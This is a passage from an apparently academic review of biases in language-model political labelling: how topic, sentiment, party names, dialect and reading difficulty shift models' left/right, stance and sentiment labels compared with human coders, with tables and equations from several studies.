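The defence fails if the topic effect differs between the two articles, which can happen even when they cover the same event. The system groups articles by text similarity, then has a language model check the groups using headlines. On 1 October 2024, one group contained 65 articles about the vice-presidential debate. One outlet might cover the candidates' exchange on abortion and another their exchange on immigration. Both articles belong in the group, but their different topics may shift GPT-4o's scores in opposite directions.

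The topic must also add a fixed amount to the score. If GPT-4o instead averages the topic and the argument, the two climate articles score −1.5 and 0.5. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from four points to two. If the model relies more on topic for some subjects than for others, a user can't tell whether outlets really disagree less about those subjects.

The dashboard also shows each outlet's average lean by topic, so many of its comparisons are not limited to a single event. *Media Bias Detector* gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, which looks neutral overall, more Republican on immigration and slightly more Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. This may describe its coverage accurately, but a newspaper that favoured neither side would look much the same if GPT-4o added its usual topic associations to every score.

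Results for other outlets show that topic does not always decide the label. Haider and colleagues found that Fox News leaned right on the environment, despite the model's association between climate and Democrats, and that Breitbart leaned right even on subjects such as sports and travel. Topic therefore probably affects the label most when an article's argument is weak or mixed, and least when the article is openly partisan.

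An article's topic can distort even a comparison between the article and its own headline. Haider and colleagues scored headlines separately and found them more Republican on average than the articles beneath them, especially in business and economic news. They suggest that editors may frame headlines this way deliberately, and point out that headlines and articles do not differ in the same way on tone. But they gave GPT-4o the article's topic when it scored headlines and not when it scored articles. If the model associates the economy with Republicans, naming the topic could shift a headline's score to the right, because a headline contains few other clues. Tone scores would not show the same shift, because tone has no such link to a party.

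### Other models and other topics

GPT-4o's associations may not hold for other models. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen 2.5 to label news articles left, centre or right. The articles covered elections (4,232), immigration (1,136), race and racism (421), LGBT issues (282) and abortion (251).

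All four models recognised left-leaning articles better on immigration than on any other topic, and immigration was also one of the topics where they most often labelled right-leaning articles left. If they had treated immigration as a Republican topic, they should have labelled too many articles on it right instead. One possible explanation is that a topic can be associated with a party and also with a position that party opposes. Republicans talk about immigration a great deal, but Ceron and colleagues found that most texts in Dolma that take a position on restricting migration oppose restrictions. A prompt that asks for "left" or "right" may draw on the association with a position more than a prompt that asks about parties does.

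The direction of the errors also seemed to vary by topic. On a scale from −1 (all leftward) to 1 (all rightward), DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20 for elections and −0.49 for race. These figures are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues counted a right-leaning article labelled centre as a leftward error, but did not count a left-leaning article labelled centre as a rightward error. A model that often labels articles centre will look more biased to the left than it is.

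### Tone towards a topic

An article's tone towards a topic or politician can also affect its label. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) measured this effect on 9,830 articles with AllSides ratings. The study compared left, centre and right labels from AllSides' experts, zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 AllSides labels.

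Llama 3.3 also picked out the people, organisations and ideas in each article and rated the article's sentiment towards each from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). An older Llama model matched these to AllSides topics such as "Donald Trump" or "Healthcare", and Chatterjee combined the ratings into a score for each topic. Chatterjee used the same sentiment scores with all four sets of labels, so any difference in the results had to come from the labels.

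A simple correlation between sentiment and labels could mislead, because some topics attract both a particular tone and a particular kind of outlet. Chatterjee used a method called double machine learning to adjust for this. One model predicts an article's label Y, coded 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right, from the topics in the article. A second model predicts its sentiment score F from the same information. For a single topic, the estimated effect is then

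θ = Σ(F − F̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ(F − F̂)²,

where F̂ and Ŷ are the predictions. It is positive if articles that are more favourable to Trump than their topics would suggest also have labels further right than their topics would suggest. Chatterjee estimated the effects of the 20 most common topics together, each with the sentiment towards the others held fixed.

The table shows how far the expected label moves when sentiment rises by one standard deviation. The first six topics had a significant effect on all four sets of labels. Immigration had no significant effect on any of them.

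| Sentiment towards | AllSides experts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |
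| Immigration | −0.010 | +0.011 | −0.009 | +0.017 |

Among the 1,424 articles about Trump, Chatterjee also compared those at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment towards him. The experts labelled the more favourable articles 0.135 of a category further right, compared with 0.255 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.158 for the fine-tuned version and 0.316 for Llama. The experts' difference was not quite statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.270). The article's sentiment towards politics in general accounted for very little of the effect.

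The study describes the zero-shot effects as two to three times as large as the experts', but this is true only for Trump. For the other five significant topics, they are 1.1 to 1.5 times as large, and the confidence intervals overlap. Because the models and experts labeled the same articles, a direct test might still find these differences significant. But it is too early to conclude that zero-shot models exaggerate the importance of sentiment in general. They may have learned an especially strong association with Trump, who dominated American political news for years.

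Accuracy does not reveal this problem. Llama had a higher macro-F1 than GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning (0.55 versus 0.50), yet its Trump effect was larger. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 to 0.72 and brought its Trump effect close to the experts'. Similarly, when Chatterjee combined topics on elections and campaigns into one group, a more positive tone moved the zero-shot labels significantly to the right, but not the experts' labels or the fine-tuned model's. Chatterjee suggests that the zero-shot models relied on a superficial cue here and that fine-tuning removed this reliance.

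These tests examine whether a classifier relies too much on sentiment. They don't directly test the related shortcut of labelling by topic alone, because the method adjusts for which topics are present. An article that praises Trump usually does support the right, so a good classifier should give sentiment some weight. It gives sentiment too much weight if, for example, it labels a conservative's attack on Trump's tariffs "left" because the article is hostile to him.

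### How far to trust the comparison with people

Using Llama for both the sentiment scores and the political labels is a weakness of the design. If Llama misreads sarcastic praise of Trump as sincere, it will give the article a positive sentiment score and may also label it "right", so a single mistake strengthens the apparent link between sentiment and label. Chatterjee ran the two tasks in separate sessions, but Llama can still make the same mistake in both.

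Random error in the sentiment scores would also make the experts' effect look too small, multiplying it by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true sentiment and E is the variance of the error. If a quarter of the variation in the scores is error, a true effect of 0.057 appears as 0.043, the experts' figure for Trump. No person checked the scores, so the size of the error is unknown.

Llama's double role doesn't fully explain the results for GPT-4o-mini, which had a Trump effect twice as large as the experts' even though it did not supply the sentiment scores. The two models probably learned from similar text, so they might misread some articles in the same way. Repeating the analysis with sentiment scores from people would settle the matter.

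The AllSides labels may also reflect an article's publisher rather than its content. Chatterjee describes them as expert ratings of individual articles, but the collection builds on the corpus from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), where an article's label rarely differs from its publisher's. If so, a model that labels a pro-Trump column in a left-rated newspaper "right" adds to the apparent exaggeration, even though its label may be more accurate.

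The fall after fine-tuning is ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to weigh tone more sensibly, or it may have learned to recognise each publisher's style and give that publisher's usual label. Chatterjee did not adjust for the outlet. Testing the model on outlets that were not in its training examples would help distinguish these explanations.

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reliance on sentiment without using AllSides labels. It compared GPT-5 and several older models with human labels on about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. The models relied too much on sentiment towards the people and groups named in a post, and often mistook a quoted speaker's view for the author's. GPT-5 agreed with people best without labelled examples, but its agreement beyond chance was only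 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between the human annotators. The labels recorded bias against Israel or Palestine rather than left or right, so the study shows only that a newer model still relies on sentiment, not how this affects the two American parties.

### The case for using topic

A defender of these labels could reply that topic is evidence of political leaning, because choosing what to cover is a political act. Haider and colleagues found that Breitbart, and to a lesser extent Fox News, devoted much more of its coverage to immigration policy than CNN or the Guardian did. They also cite research in which the amount of crime coverage did not follow official crime rates, which suggests that editors choose how much to cover crime. A label that ignored topic entirely would not reflect these choices.

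Politicians make similar choices about which articles to share. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, used these choices to measure slant in newspapers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 182,538 articles that American politicians had posted on Twitter, training it to predict the party of the politician who shared each one. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on articles held back from training. The task does not separate topic from argument, so if Democrats share more climate stories, a neutral climate story will look more Democratic.

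The resulting scores still matched human judgement fairly well. Boxell and colleagues compared them with ratings by people who had read political articles without seeing the outlet's name. The model put more than 70% of the articles that these people considered clearly partisan on the correct side, and it did better than older methods based on words and phrases. Topic may therefore help a model predict how readers will see an article. It can also help identify the author's side, as the odds example in an earlier section showed.

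These reasons justify using topic for some purposes, but not for deciding which side an article supports. An outlet can lean by selection, when its choice of subjects favours one side, or by argument, when its articles favour one side's position on those subjects. Selection is a pattern across many articles, so a single article cannot reveal it. The Associated Press and Breitbart could publish the same factual report on a border crossing. The report might be part of a pattern at Breitbart and not at the Associated Press, but a model that sees only the text has to give both copies the same label.

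An outlet's average score mixes the two kinds of lean. Suppose outlet 1 devotes 80% of its articles to crime and 20% to climate, while outlet 2 does the reverse. Every article is neutral, but the model gives each crime article 1 and each climate article −1. The outlets then average 0.6 and −0.6, a gap of 1.2 points, although they treat each subject identically. In general, the gap is

Σ (p₁ − p₂)s̄ + Σ p̄(s₁ − s₂),

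summed over topics, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each outlet's coverage given to a topic, s₁ and s₂ are its average scores on that topic, and p̄ and s̄ are averages of the two outlets' values. The first sum is the contribution of selection and the second that of argument. In this example the first is 1.2 and the second is zero.

The Media Bias Detector already counts how many articles each outlet publishes on each topic, so if topic also affects the lean scores, topic selection is counted twice. An outlet that covers immigration heavily has a larger share of immigration articles in the topic chart and also appears more Republican in the lean chart. The size of the second effect depends on associations that GPT-4o picked up in training, which its developers warn may shift over time. A researcher who wants to measure lean by topic selection could instead openly assign each topic a weight,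 for instance from surveys of which party voters associate with it.

The selection of stories is also hard to interpret politically. Haider and colleagues note that the New York Times ran ten front-page articles on Hillary Clinton's emails in the eight days before the 2016 election, a striking emphasis that hardly helped the Democrats. The news itself also changes. Boxell and colleagues found that several national newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, moved sharply left after that election. With Donald Trump in office, Democratic politicians probably had more reason to share stories about the government's problems. A measure based on sharing could therefore move left even if the newspapers' arguments stayed the same.

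The boundary between selection and argument is sometimes unclear. Haider and colleagues give the example of a story on the economy that stresses high inflation but omits rising employment and wages. This selection of facts supports a negative view of the government's record. It is reasonable to count it as part of the article's argument, because it affects what a reader will conclude about the subject. Detecting it requires knowledge of the omitted facts, which other outlets' articles on the same event may supply.

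### Testing the distinction on hard cases

The table applies the distinction to four invented articles. The second column uses the associations that *Media Bias Detector* reports for GPT-4o.

| Article | Label from topic alone | What the text supports | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual report of a robbery | Right | Neither side | No political leaning |
| A column calling for shorter prison sentences | Right | A policy more common on the left | Left |
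| A conservative case against a carbon tax | Left | A policy more common on the right | Right |
| A conservative case for a carbon tax | Left | A left-wing policy, for right-wing reasons | Depends on the definition |

Many labelling schemes have no suitable label for the robbery report. *We Can Detect Your Bias* uses "centre" for articles that favour a centrist ideology, not for articles without political bias, such as sports reports. If a prompt offers only left, centre and right, the model has to assign a political position to a text that may not have one. For example, *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) used BERT, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to label Guardian articles. For a feature about a Russian Sami smoking fish, two of the models chose "left" and the third chose "centre". The models may have associated indigenous peoples with the left or recognised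 the Guardian's style, but "not political" would have been a better label.

The robbery case becomes harder when an outlet publishes a factual report every day on a crime committed by an immigrant. Each report may be accurate and neutral, but the series encourages readers to see immigrants as dangerous. It is better to label the individual reports neutral and compare the outlet's choice of crimes with police records or with other outlets' coverage. Labelling every report "right" would capture the slant of the series, but it would also mislabel the same kind of report in a local newspaper that covers all crime.

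An article making the conservative case for a carbon tax is hard to label as left or right even without a topic effect. It might argue that a tax is cheaper than regulation and that the government should return the revenue to households. Its stance is easy to label, since it supports the tax, but its leaning depends on whether "left" and "right" refer to the policy or to the principles behind it. A model that labels the article "left" may be responding to the policy it supports or only to its topic.

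To find out which, a researcher could write a second article with the same conservative principles but the opposite conclusion. If the model labels this one "left" too, it is probably relying on the topic. A fuller test would use a progressive and a conservative article on each of two topics, with all four articles similar in length and strength of argument. Suppose a model gives these scores, on a scale from −5 (Democratic) to 5 (Republican).

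| Topic | Progressive article | Conservative article | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Climate | −4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Crime | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |

Changing the argument moves the score by five points on both topics, and changing the topic moves it by three. All four scores are on the correct side of zero, so the model seems to have identified each article's political side. But if scores from −1 to 1 count as neutral, as they did when Haider and colleagues chose articles for their human check, the conservative article on climate and the progressive article on crime are both labelled neutral. A topic effect can therefore make a classifier miss political articles that depart from a party's usual subjects, even if it never assigns an article to the wrong side.

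## When a party name or a way of writing decides the label

A researcher can test how a party name affects a label by attaching several names in turn to the same sentence and asking the model for a label each time. Only the name changes, so any consistent difference between the labels must come from it. The effect of an argument is much harder to isolate, because the researcher has to write two versions of an article, which may differ in more than their argument. Political scientists call a party name used this way a party cue, and they tested its effect on people before anyone tested it on language models.

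### The same statements for people and models

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed the party names. For each of ten coders, they randomly gave every statement either no party name or the name of the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence with "We Social Democrats". The coders then labelled every statement as positive, negative or neutral/unclear towards immigration.

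The coders labelled statements more positively when the Greens' name was attached and more negatively when the Freedom Party's was. The two centrist names had no detectable effect. The study's abstract mistakenly reverses the Freedom Party result, but the coefficients in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix show the negative effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Because the models retain nothing between separate requests, they could show each model all five versions of every statement. They repeated this ten times and kept the most common label.

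The table compares results from an ordered logistic regression, a standard method for labels with a natural order. A positive number means that adding the name made the labels more positive.

| Party name | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

All four names had a statistically significant effect on the models, including the two centrist names that did not affect people. Even with a margin of error of about 0.39 either way in the human estimates, people clearly reacted less than models to the Social Democrats' name. For the People's Party, the models' figure of −0.37 lies within the human estimate's margin of error, so people and models may not differ.

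### Why the effect is 45.6 points or 13.9

The 2024 preprint by Vallejo Vera and Driggers reports that the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 45.6 percentage points in models, compared with 22 in people. It also gives a figure of 13.9 points for the models. The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), reports only the smaller model figure. Both model figures come from the same labels but measure different things.

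In the regression, the probability of a positive label is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − a − b)),

where a is how positive the statement is by itself, b is the effect of the party name, and c is a threshold. The first version of the regression estimates how a varies between statements, and gives c = 1.78 and b = 2.19 for the Greens. For a statement in the middle of the range (a = 0), the name raises the probability from 14% to 60%, which is the 45.6-point effect. For a clearly positive statement with a = 6, the probability is already about 99% and can hardly rise. For a clearly negative one with a = −6, it stays below 1% with or without the name.

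The second version ignores differences between statements. It gives c = 0.33 and b = 0.56, so the probability rises from 42% to 56%, or by 13.9 points. This is roughly the average change over all 200 statements, many of which are too clear for a party name to matter. It is therefore the better figure for estimating how far party names would distort a whole dataset like this one. The larger figure is how much a party name can change the probability for a single statement that could go either way.

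The human figure of 22 points comes from the first version, so it is not comparable with 13.9. The appendix to the 2017 study, which uses a similar regression called a probit, provides enough data to calculate a rough human average. The Greens' effect there is 0.632, and the variance between statements is 7.1 times that of the random noise. Averaging over statements shrinks the effect to 0.632/√(1 + 7.1) ≈ 0.22, which corresponds to at most 9 percentage points.

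| Rise in "positive" labels under the Greens' name | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statement in the middle of the range | 22 points | 45.6 points |
| Average over all statements | about 9 points | 13.9 points |

Models react more strongly than people by both measures, about twice as strongly by the first and about one and a half times as strongly by the second. The first may exaggerate the difference because the regression measures each effect relative to random variation in the labels, and labels from ten people probably vary more than those from a model whose answers the researchers reduced to a majority vote. The gap is wider for the Freedom Party, whose name raised the share of "negative" labels by an average of 17.2 points in models and, by the same rough calculation, about 6 points in people.

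### Issue positions and general reputation

A party name could affect a label because the model has learned the party's position on the issue, or because it associates the party with praise or criticism in general. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated their test on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and the party names no longer had systematically different effects. This suggests that the names affected the immigration labels because the model had learned the parties' positions on immigration. A generally bad reputation should have lowered the Freedom Party's labels on other subjects too.

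A politician's general reputation seems to matter more when the label is about that politician. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. One sentence described someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and its sentiment should be the same whoever is named.

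Inconsistency here is the entropy of the labels each sentence received across names, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of names that received each label. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if every name gets the same label and 1 if half get "positive" and half "neutral". Average entropy was above zero for every combination of model and language. Left-wing and centrist politicians tended to receive more positive labels, and right-wing and far-right politicians more negative ones. These differences were larger in Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B than in smaller models from the same families.

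Political reputation explains only part of the inconsistency. When Elbouanani and colleagues used invented names matched to the politicians' gender, age and country, the inconsistency fell but did not disappear. The models may have reacted to the nationality a name suggests, for example.

Names can also affect labels for political leaning. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Park and Kim in which a news outlet's name moved a model's bias label for the same article towards the outlet's known leaning. A model given the outlet's name may therefore label a conservative column in a left-leaning newspaper too far left. Models also differ in how they use source names. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models and found that naming a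 source disrupted the agreement between them.

### Party names and parliamentary votes

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, tested whether a party's name changes a model's support for a motion. They asked models to vote for or against real motions from three parliaments. Each model voted first without a party name, then again with the motion attributed to each party in turn.

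| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties | Votes with a party name, per model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | 40,515 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | 95,256 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | 24,800 |

The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each party x, the researchers calculated an Entity Bias Index,

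EBI(x) = (100%/n) Σ [R(x, i) − R(none, i)],

where n is the number of motions, and R is 1 if the model votes for motion i and 0 if it votes against. If a party's name turns 150 of 1,000 votes from "for" to "against" and 50 the other way, the index is −10%. The index shows the net change, so it can be close to zero even when a name changes many votes.

The clearest negative effects came from the names of conservative and far-right parties, including the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini had a strong bias against right-wing parties in all three countries. Positive effects were weaker and less consistent. Party names also affected some models regardless of the party's politics. Mistral 7B, for instance, became less supportive when nearly any Norwegian party was named.

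These votes are weaker evidence about labelling than the Austrian experiment. A model could interpret a Vox motion correctly and still vote against it because it tends to oppose Vox's policies, as many human voters would. Chen and colleagues also gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes action, without the reasons for it, so a party name could have supplied some of the missing context.

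Yeste and colleagues also measured support in a newer experiment, carried out before Spain's general election of November 2026. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of the three main parties, removed identifying names, and presented each post both without an author and under each leader's name. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, playing various invented people, rated the posts from −1 (reject) to 1 (support). Naming the centre-left Pedro Sánchez or the centre-right Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, while naming Santiago Abascal, the leader of Vox, lowered it by 0.19.

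The experiment had no version with an invented politician's name, so some of the fall may be a reaction to any named politician. Such a reaction cannot explain the additional 0.09 for Abascal. The effect of a name also depended on the persona the prompt assigned to the model. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least and right-wing ones penalised Feijóo least, even though the prompt never stated their ideology.

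### When a party name is fair evidence

A party name can help a model label a text correctly, because the same words can mean different things from different parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The Greens would probably be promising help, while the Freedom Party would probably be promising restrictions. A party name could also correct an error based on topic. If the input identified the author of the carbon tax article as a Republican senator, a model might be less likely to label the article "left".

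The coding instructions determine whether a coder or model may use the party's name. The name is relevant evidence if the task is to identify the policy the party intends, just as the topic is relevant to guessing an author's side. But if the task is to label only what the words convey, the sentence about "the situation with the immigrants" is unclear no matter who wrote it.

The Austrian instructions fall between these two cases. Coders judge what stance "this statement" conveys and may answer "unclear", which suggests that they should rely on the words. But they are not told to disregard the party, and its name appears in the statement, so a coder could reasonably treat it as part of the text.

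Vallejo Vera and Driggers removed this ambiguity in another version of the prompt, which told the models to ignore the party. The party names still affected the labels in the same direction and by a similar amount. The defence fails here because the models used information that the instructions had excluded. But all four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

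The party names also affected the models' labels differently from those of people who had the same information. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.68 for statements under the Social Democrats' name but only 0.37 under the Freedom Party's. When a statement already seemed negative without a party name, adding the Freedom Party's name led the models to label it negative almost every time, while people did so 80% of the time. Some of this difference may be ordinary disagreement between people, since no coder read the same statement twice.

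For some research questions, using the party name would make the results circular. Suppose the Greens and the Freedom Party published identical manifestos made up of statements like the 200 in the experiment. On average, the Greens' name raises the share of statements the models label positive by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name lowers it by 15.9. These averages imply a gap of about 30 points between the two manifestos. A researcher using these labels to study polarisation would conclude that the parties differed widely, even though their manifestos were the same.

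A party name can also make a change in the party's position look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of a far-right party's statements on immigration are negative in one election and 40% in the next, with the rest neutral. If the party's name makes a model label half of the neutral statements negative, the measured shares are 80% and 70%. The true share of negative statements fell by 20 points, but the measured share fell by only 10.

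### Dialect and reading difficulty

Researchers can remove party names before labelling, but other clues about an author are part of how the text is written. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, examined two of them, dialect and reading difficulty. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5 whether online posts were for or against a politician or policy. They compared groups of posts by the difference in recall,

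P(correct label | true stance, group 1) − P(correct label | true stance, group 2),

calculated separately for posts in favour and posts against. A value of zero means that the model recognises that stance equally well in both groups.

The dialect test used tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. An automatic classifier identified 339 tweets as African American English and 20,575 as standard American English. The abstract stresses that models wrongly associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section describes "very little bias" related to dialect. Only FLAN-T5 seemed to make that association, and the effect was small.

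The numbers support the results section. The average size of the dialect gap, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. If the 339 tweets are divided evenly among three politicians and two stances, each group has about 56. With groups of that size, a model that recognises 75% of the tweets would show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance alone. The study therefore gives little evidence of a dialect effect, though its sample is too small to rule one out.

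Reading difficulty had a larger effect in some models. Dubreuil and colleagues measured it with a Flesch score,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words/sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables/words),

which is lower for texts with longer sentences and words. The average gap ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon. The largest differences included posts about marijuana, where Mistral was about 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition in easily readable posts than in others. That result may depend on only about 20 posts. The collection has roughly 180 posts against marijuana, and about one in ten posts overall falls into the easiest category.

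The errors did not consistently favour one political side. GPT-3.5 tended to label difficult texts as supporting Barack Obama, but also as opposing gay rights. If it had simply linked difficult writing with Democrats, it should have tended to label such texts as supporting gay rights.

Unlike the party-name experiments, this study did not change one feature while keeping the rest of the text the same. Easy-to-read posts against marijuana may also be shorter, vaguer or more sarcastic than difficult ones, which could make their stance harder to recognise. A stronger test would rewrite the same post at several reading levels and have people check that its position stayed the same.

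### Where the links come from

The party-name experiments show that a name can change a model's output, but not how the model learned what the name implies. Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the link to pretraining, but acknowledge they cannot assess how much this affects the labels. Post-training could also create or strengthen the link, for instance if human raters preferred answers that criticised a far-right party.

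Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models show stronger bias because they can learn more of the implicit patterns in their training text. The result is consistent with pretraining as a source of the bias, but larger models may also have had different post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

The other result comes from the Spanish experiment, in which Yeste and colleagues compared their left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas with 48 opinion polls from 2022 to 2026. The personas ranked the three leaders in the same order as the corresponding voters in every poll up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing voters. This suggests that the model learned how each group rates the leaders from text written before the cutoff, but the text used in post-training could have contained the same information.

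An experiment with invented parties could separate these explanations. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on text in which party A supports immigration and party B opposes it, and another copy on the same text with the names swapped. They could then give both copies identical post-training and have each label the same immigration statements, attributing every statement first to one party and then to the other. If the effects of the two names were reversed between the copies, the pretraining text would have to be the cause.

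## Whether a model's own political opinions distort its labels

Feng and colleagues' experiment left open why right-wing text helped RoBERTa detect hate speech against Christians. The text may have made the model favor Christians, or it may have familiarized the model with the insults used against them. The same two explanations are possible whenever a model makes more mistakes on one political side. Its errors may follow its expressed leaning, or it may have learned the other side's language better. More training text from the side with more errors should help if unfamiliar language causes them, but not necessarily if the model's opinions do.

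### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a detector scores every post about a group and flags a post as hateful if its score exceeds a threshold c. The scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of hateful posts one centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector then catches a share Φ(d − c) of the hateful posts and wrongly flags a share Φ(−c) of the harmless ones, where Φ(x) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

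A model that favours the group should label a post hateful on less evidence, giving a lower c. If a model knows the relevant language better, it should separate hateful from harmless posts more clearly, so its d should be higher.

| Detector | d | c | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Favours the group | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
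| Knows the language better | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Both changes raise recall to 93%, so distinguishing them requires testing on harmless posts as well, where sympathy increases false alarms and familiarity reduces them. Comparing AUC also helps, since it depends on d but not on c. If opinion is the cause, a model should wrongly flag more texts about the side it favours as hostile and miss more hostile texts about the other side, with a similar AUC for both.

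The direction of a familiarity effect is harder to predict. Attacks on Democrats come mostly from Republicans, so a model trained on more left-wing text may have learned the left's insults for the right better than the right's insults for the left. It would then be better at detecting attacks on Republicans, whereas a left-leaning opinion should make it flag more attacks on Democrats. But left-wing writers also quote and condemn attacks on their own side, and a model could learn those insults from them.

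The same reasoning applies to stance. A model that favours a politician may read unclear posts as supportive, which raises recall for the "for" label but lowers its precision. Familiarity with supporters' language should raise both.

### Stance errors that change sides

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on three collections of American political text. They classified stances as left-leaning (such as support for Hillary Clinton) or right-leaning (such as opposition to legal abortion), which gave them 1,499 left-leaning and 2,606 right-leaning texts. The table shows their published F1 scores, averaged over all eight models and four prompts.

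| Collection | Left-leaning texts | Right-leaning texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| BASIL (news articles) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| SemEval2016 (tweets on issues and Clinton) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Elections2016 (tweets on candidates) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

For both collections of tweets, the study's written description contradicts its published scores about which side's tweets the models classified better, so those columns may be swapped. Either way, the models did better on one side's tweets in SemEval2016 and on the other side's in Elections2016, even though Clinton is a target in both. Neither a fixed left-leaning opinion nor a fixed difference in familiarity would produce this reversal by itself. Ng and colleagues conclude that the skew comes mainly from the data being classified, including possible bias in the human labels.

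The design of SemEval2016 may contribute to the appearance of political bias. Every text that counts as left-leaning is labeled "for", and every text that counts as right-leaning is labeled "against", so a model that overuses either label will look politically biased whatever its opinions. Elections2016 balances the labels better, because opposition to Donald Trump counts as left-leaning and opposition to Clinton as right-leaning.

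The scores also cannot separate the effects of a model's opinions from those of familiarity. The study uses micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. On left-leaning texts alone, this is the share the model labels correctly, or recall for that side. It ignores texts from the other side that the model wrongly labels left-leaning.

Comparing the models also reveals little about whether their opinions affect their labels. Their average gaps between the two sides ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and no two models differed significantly. To show an effect, a study would need models with clearly different opinions, but most models of that period leaned the same way.

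Models seem to label some targets with more bias than others. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found larger bias when the target was abortion, feminism, Trump or Clinton. This could reflect the models' preferences, but people write about these targets with strong emotion, and the study found that models confuse sentiment with stance. A model might label an angry defence of abortion rights as opposition because of its tone. How the prompt names the target matters less. When Ng and colleagues replaced candidates' full names with surnames, average F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

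### Giving a model a political side

Researchers can test the effect of opinion more directly by telling the same model to take different sides. This leaves its weights unchanged, so a difference in labels can't come from a difference in training data. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* tested this on 688 hateful Reddit posts about political groups. For each model, the researchers chose 200 personas from the far left and 200 from the far right of the political compass. The table shows the percentage of posts the models labeled hateful.

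| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B: left / right persona | Qwen 2.5 32B: left / right persona | Llama 3.1 70B: left / right persona |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
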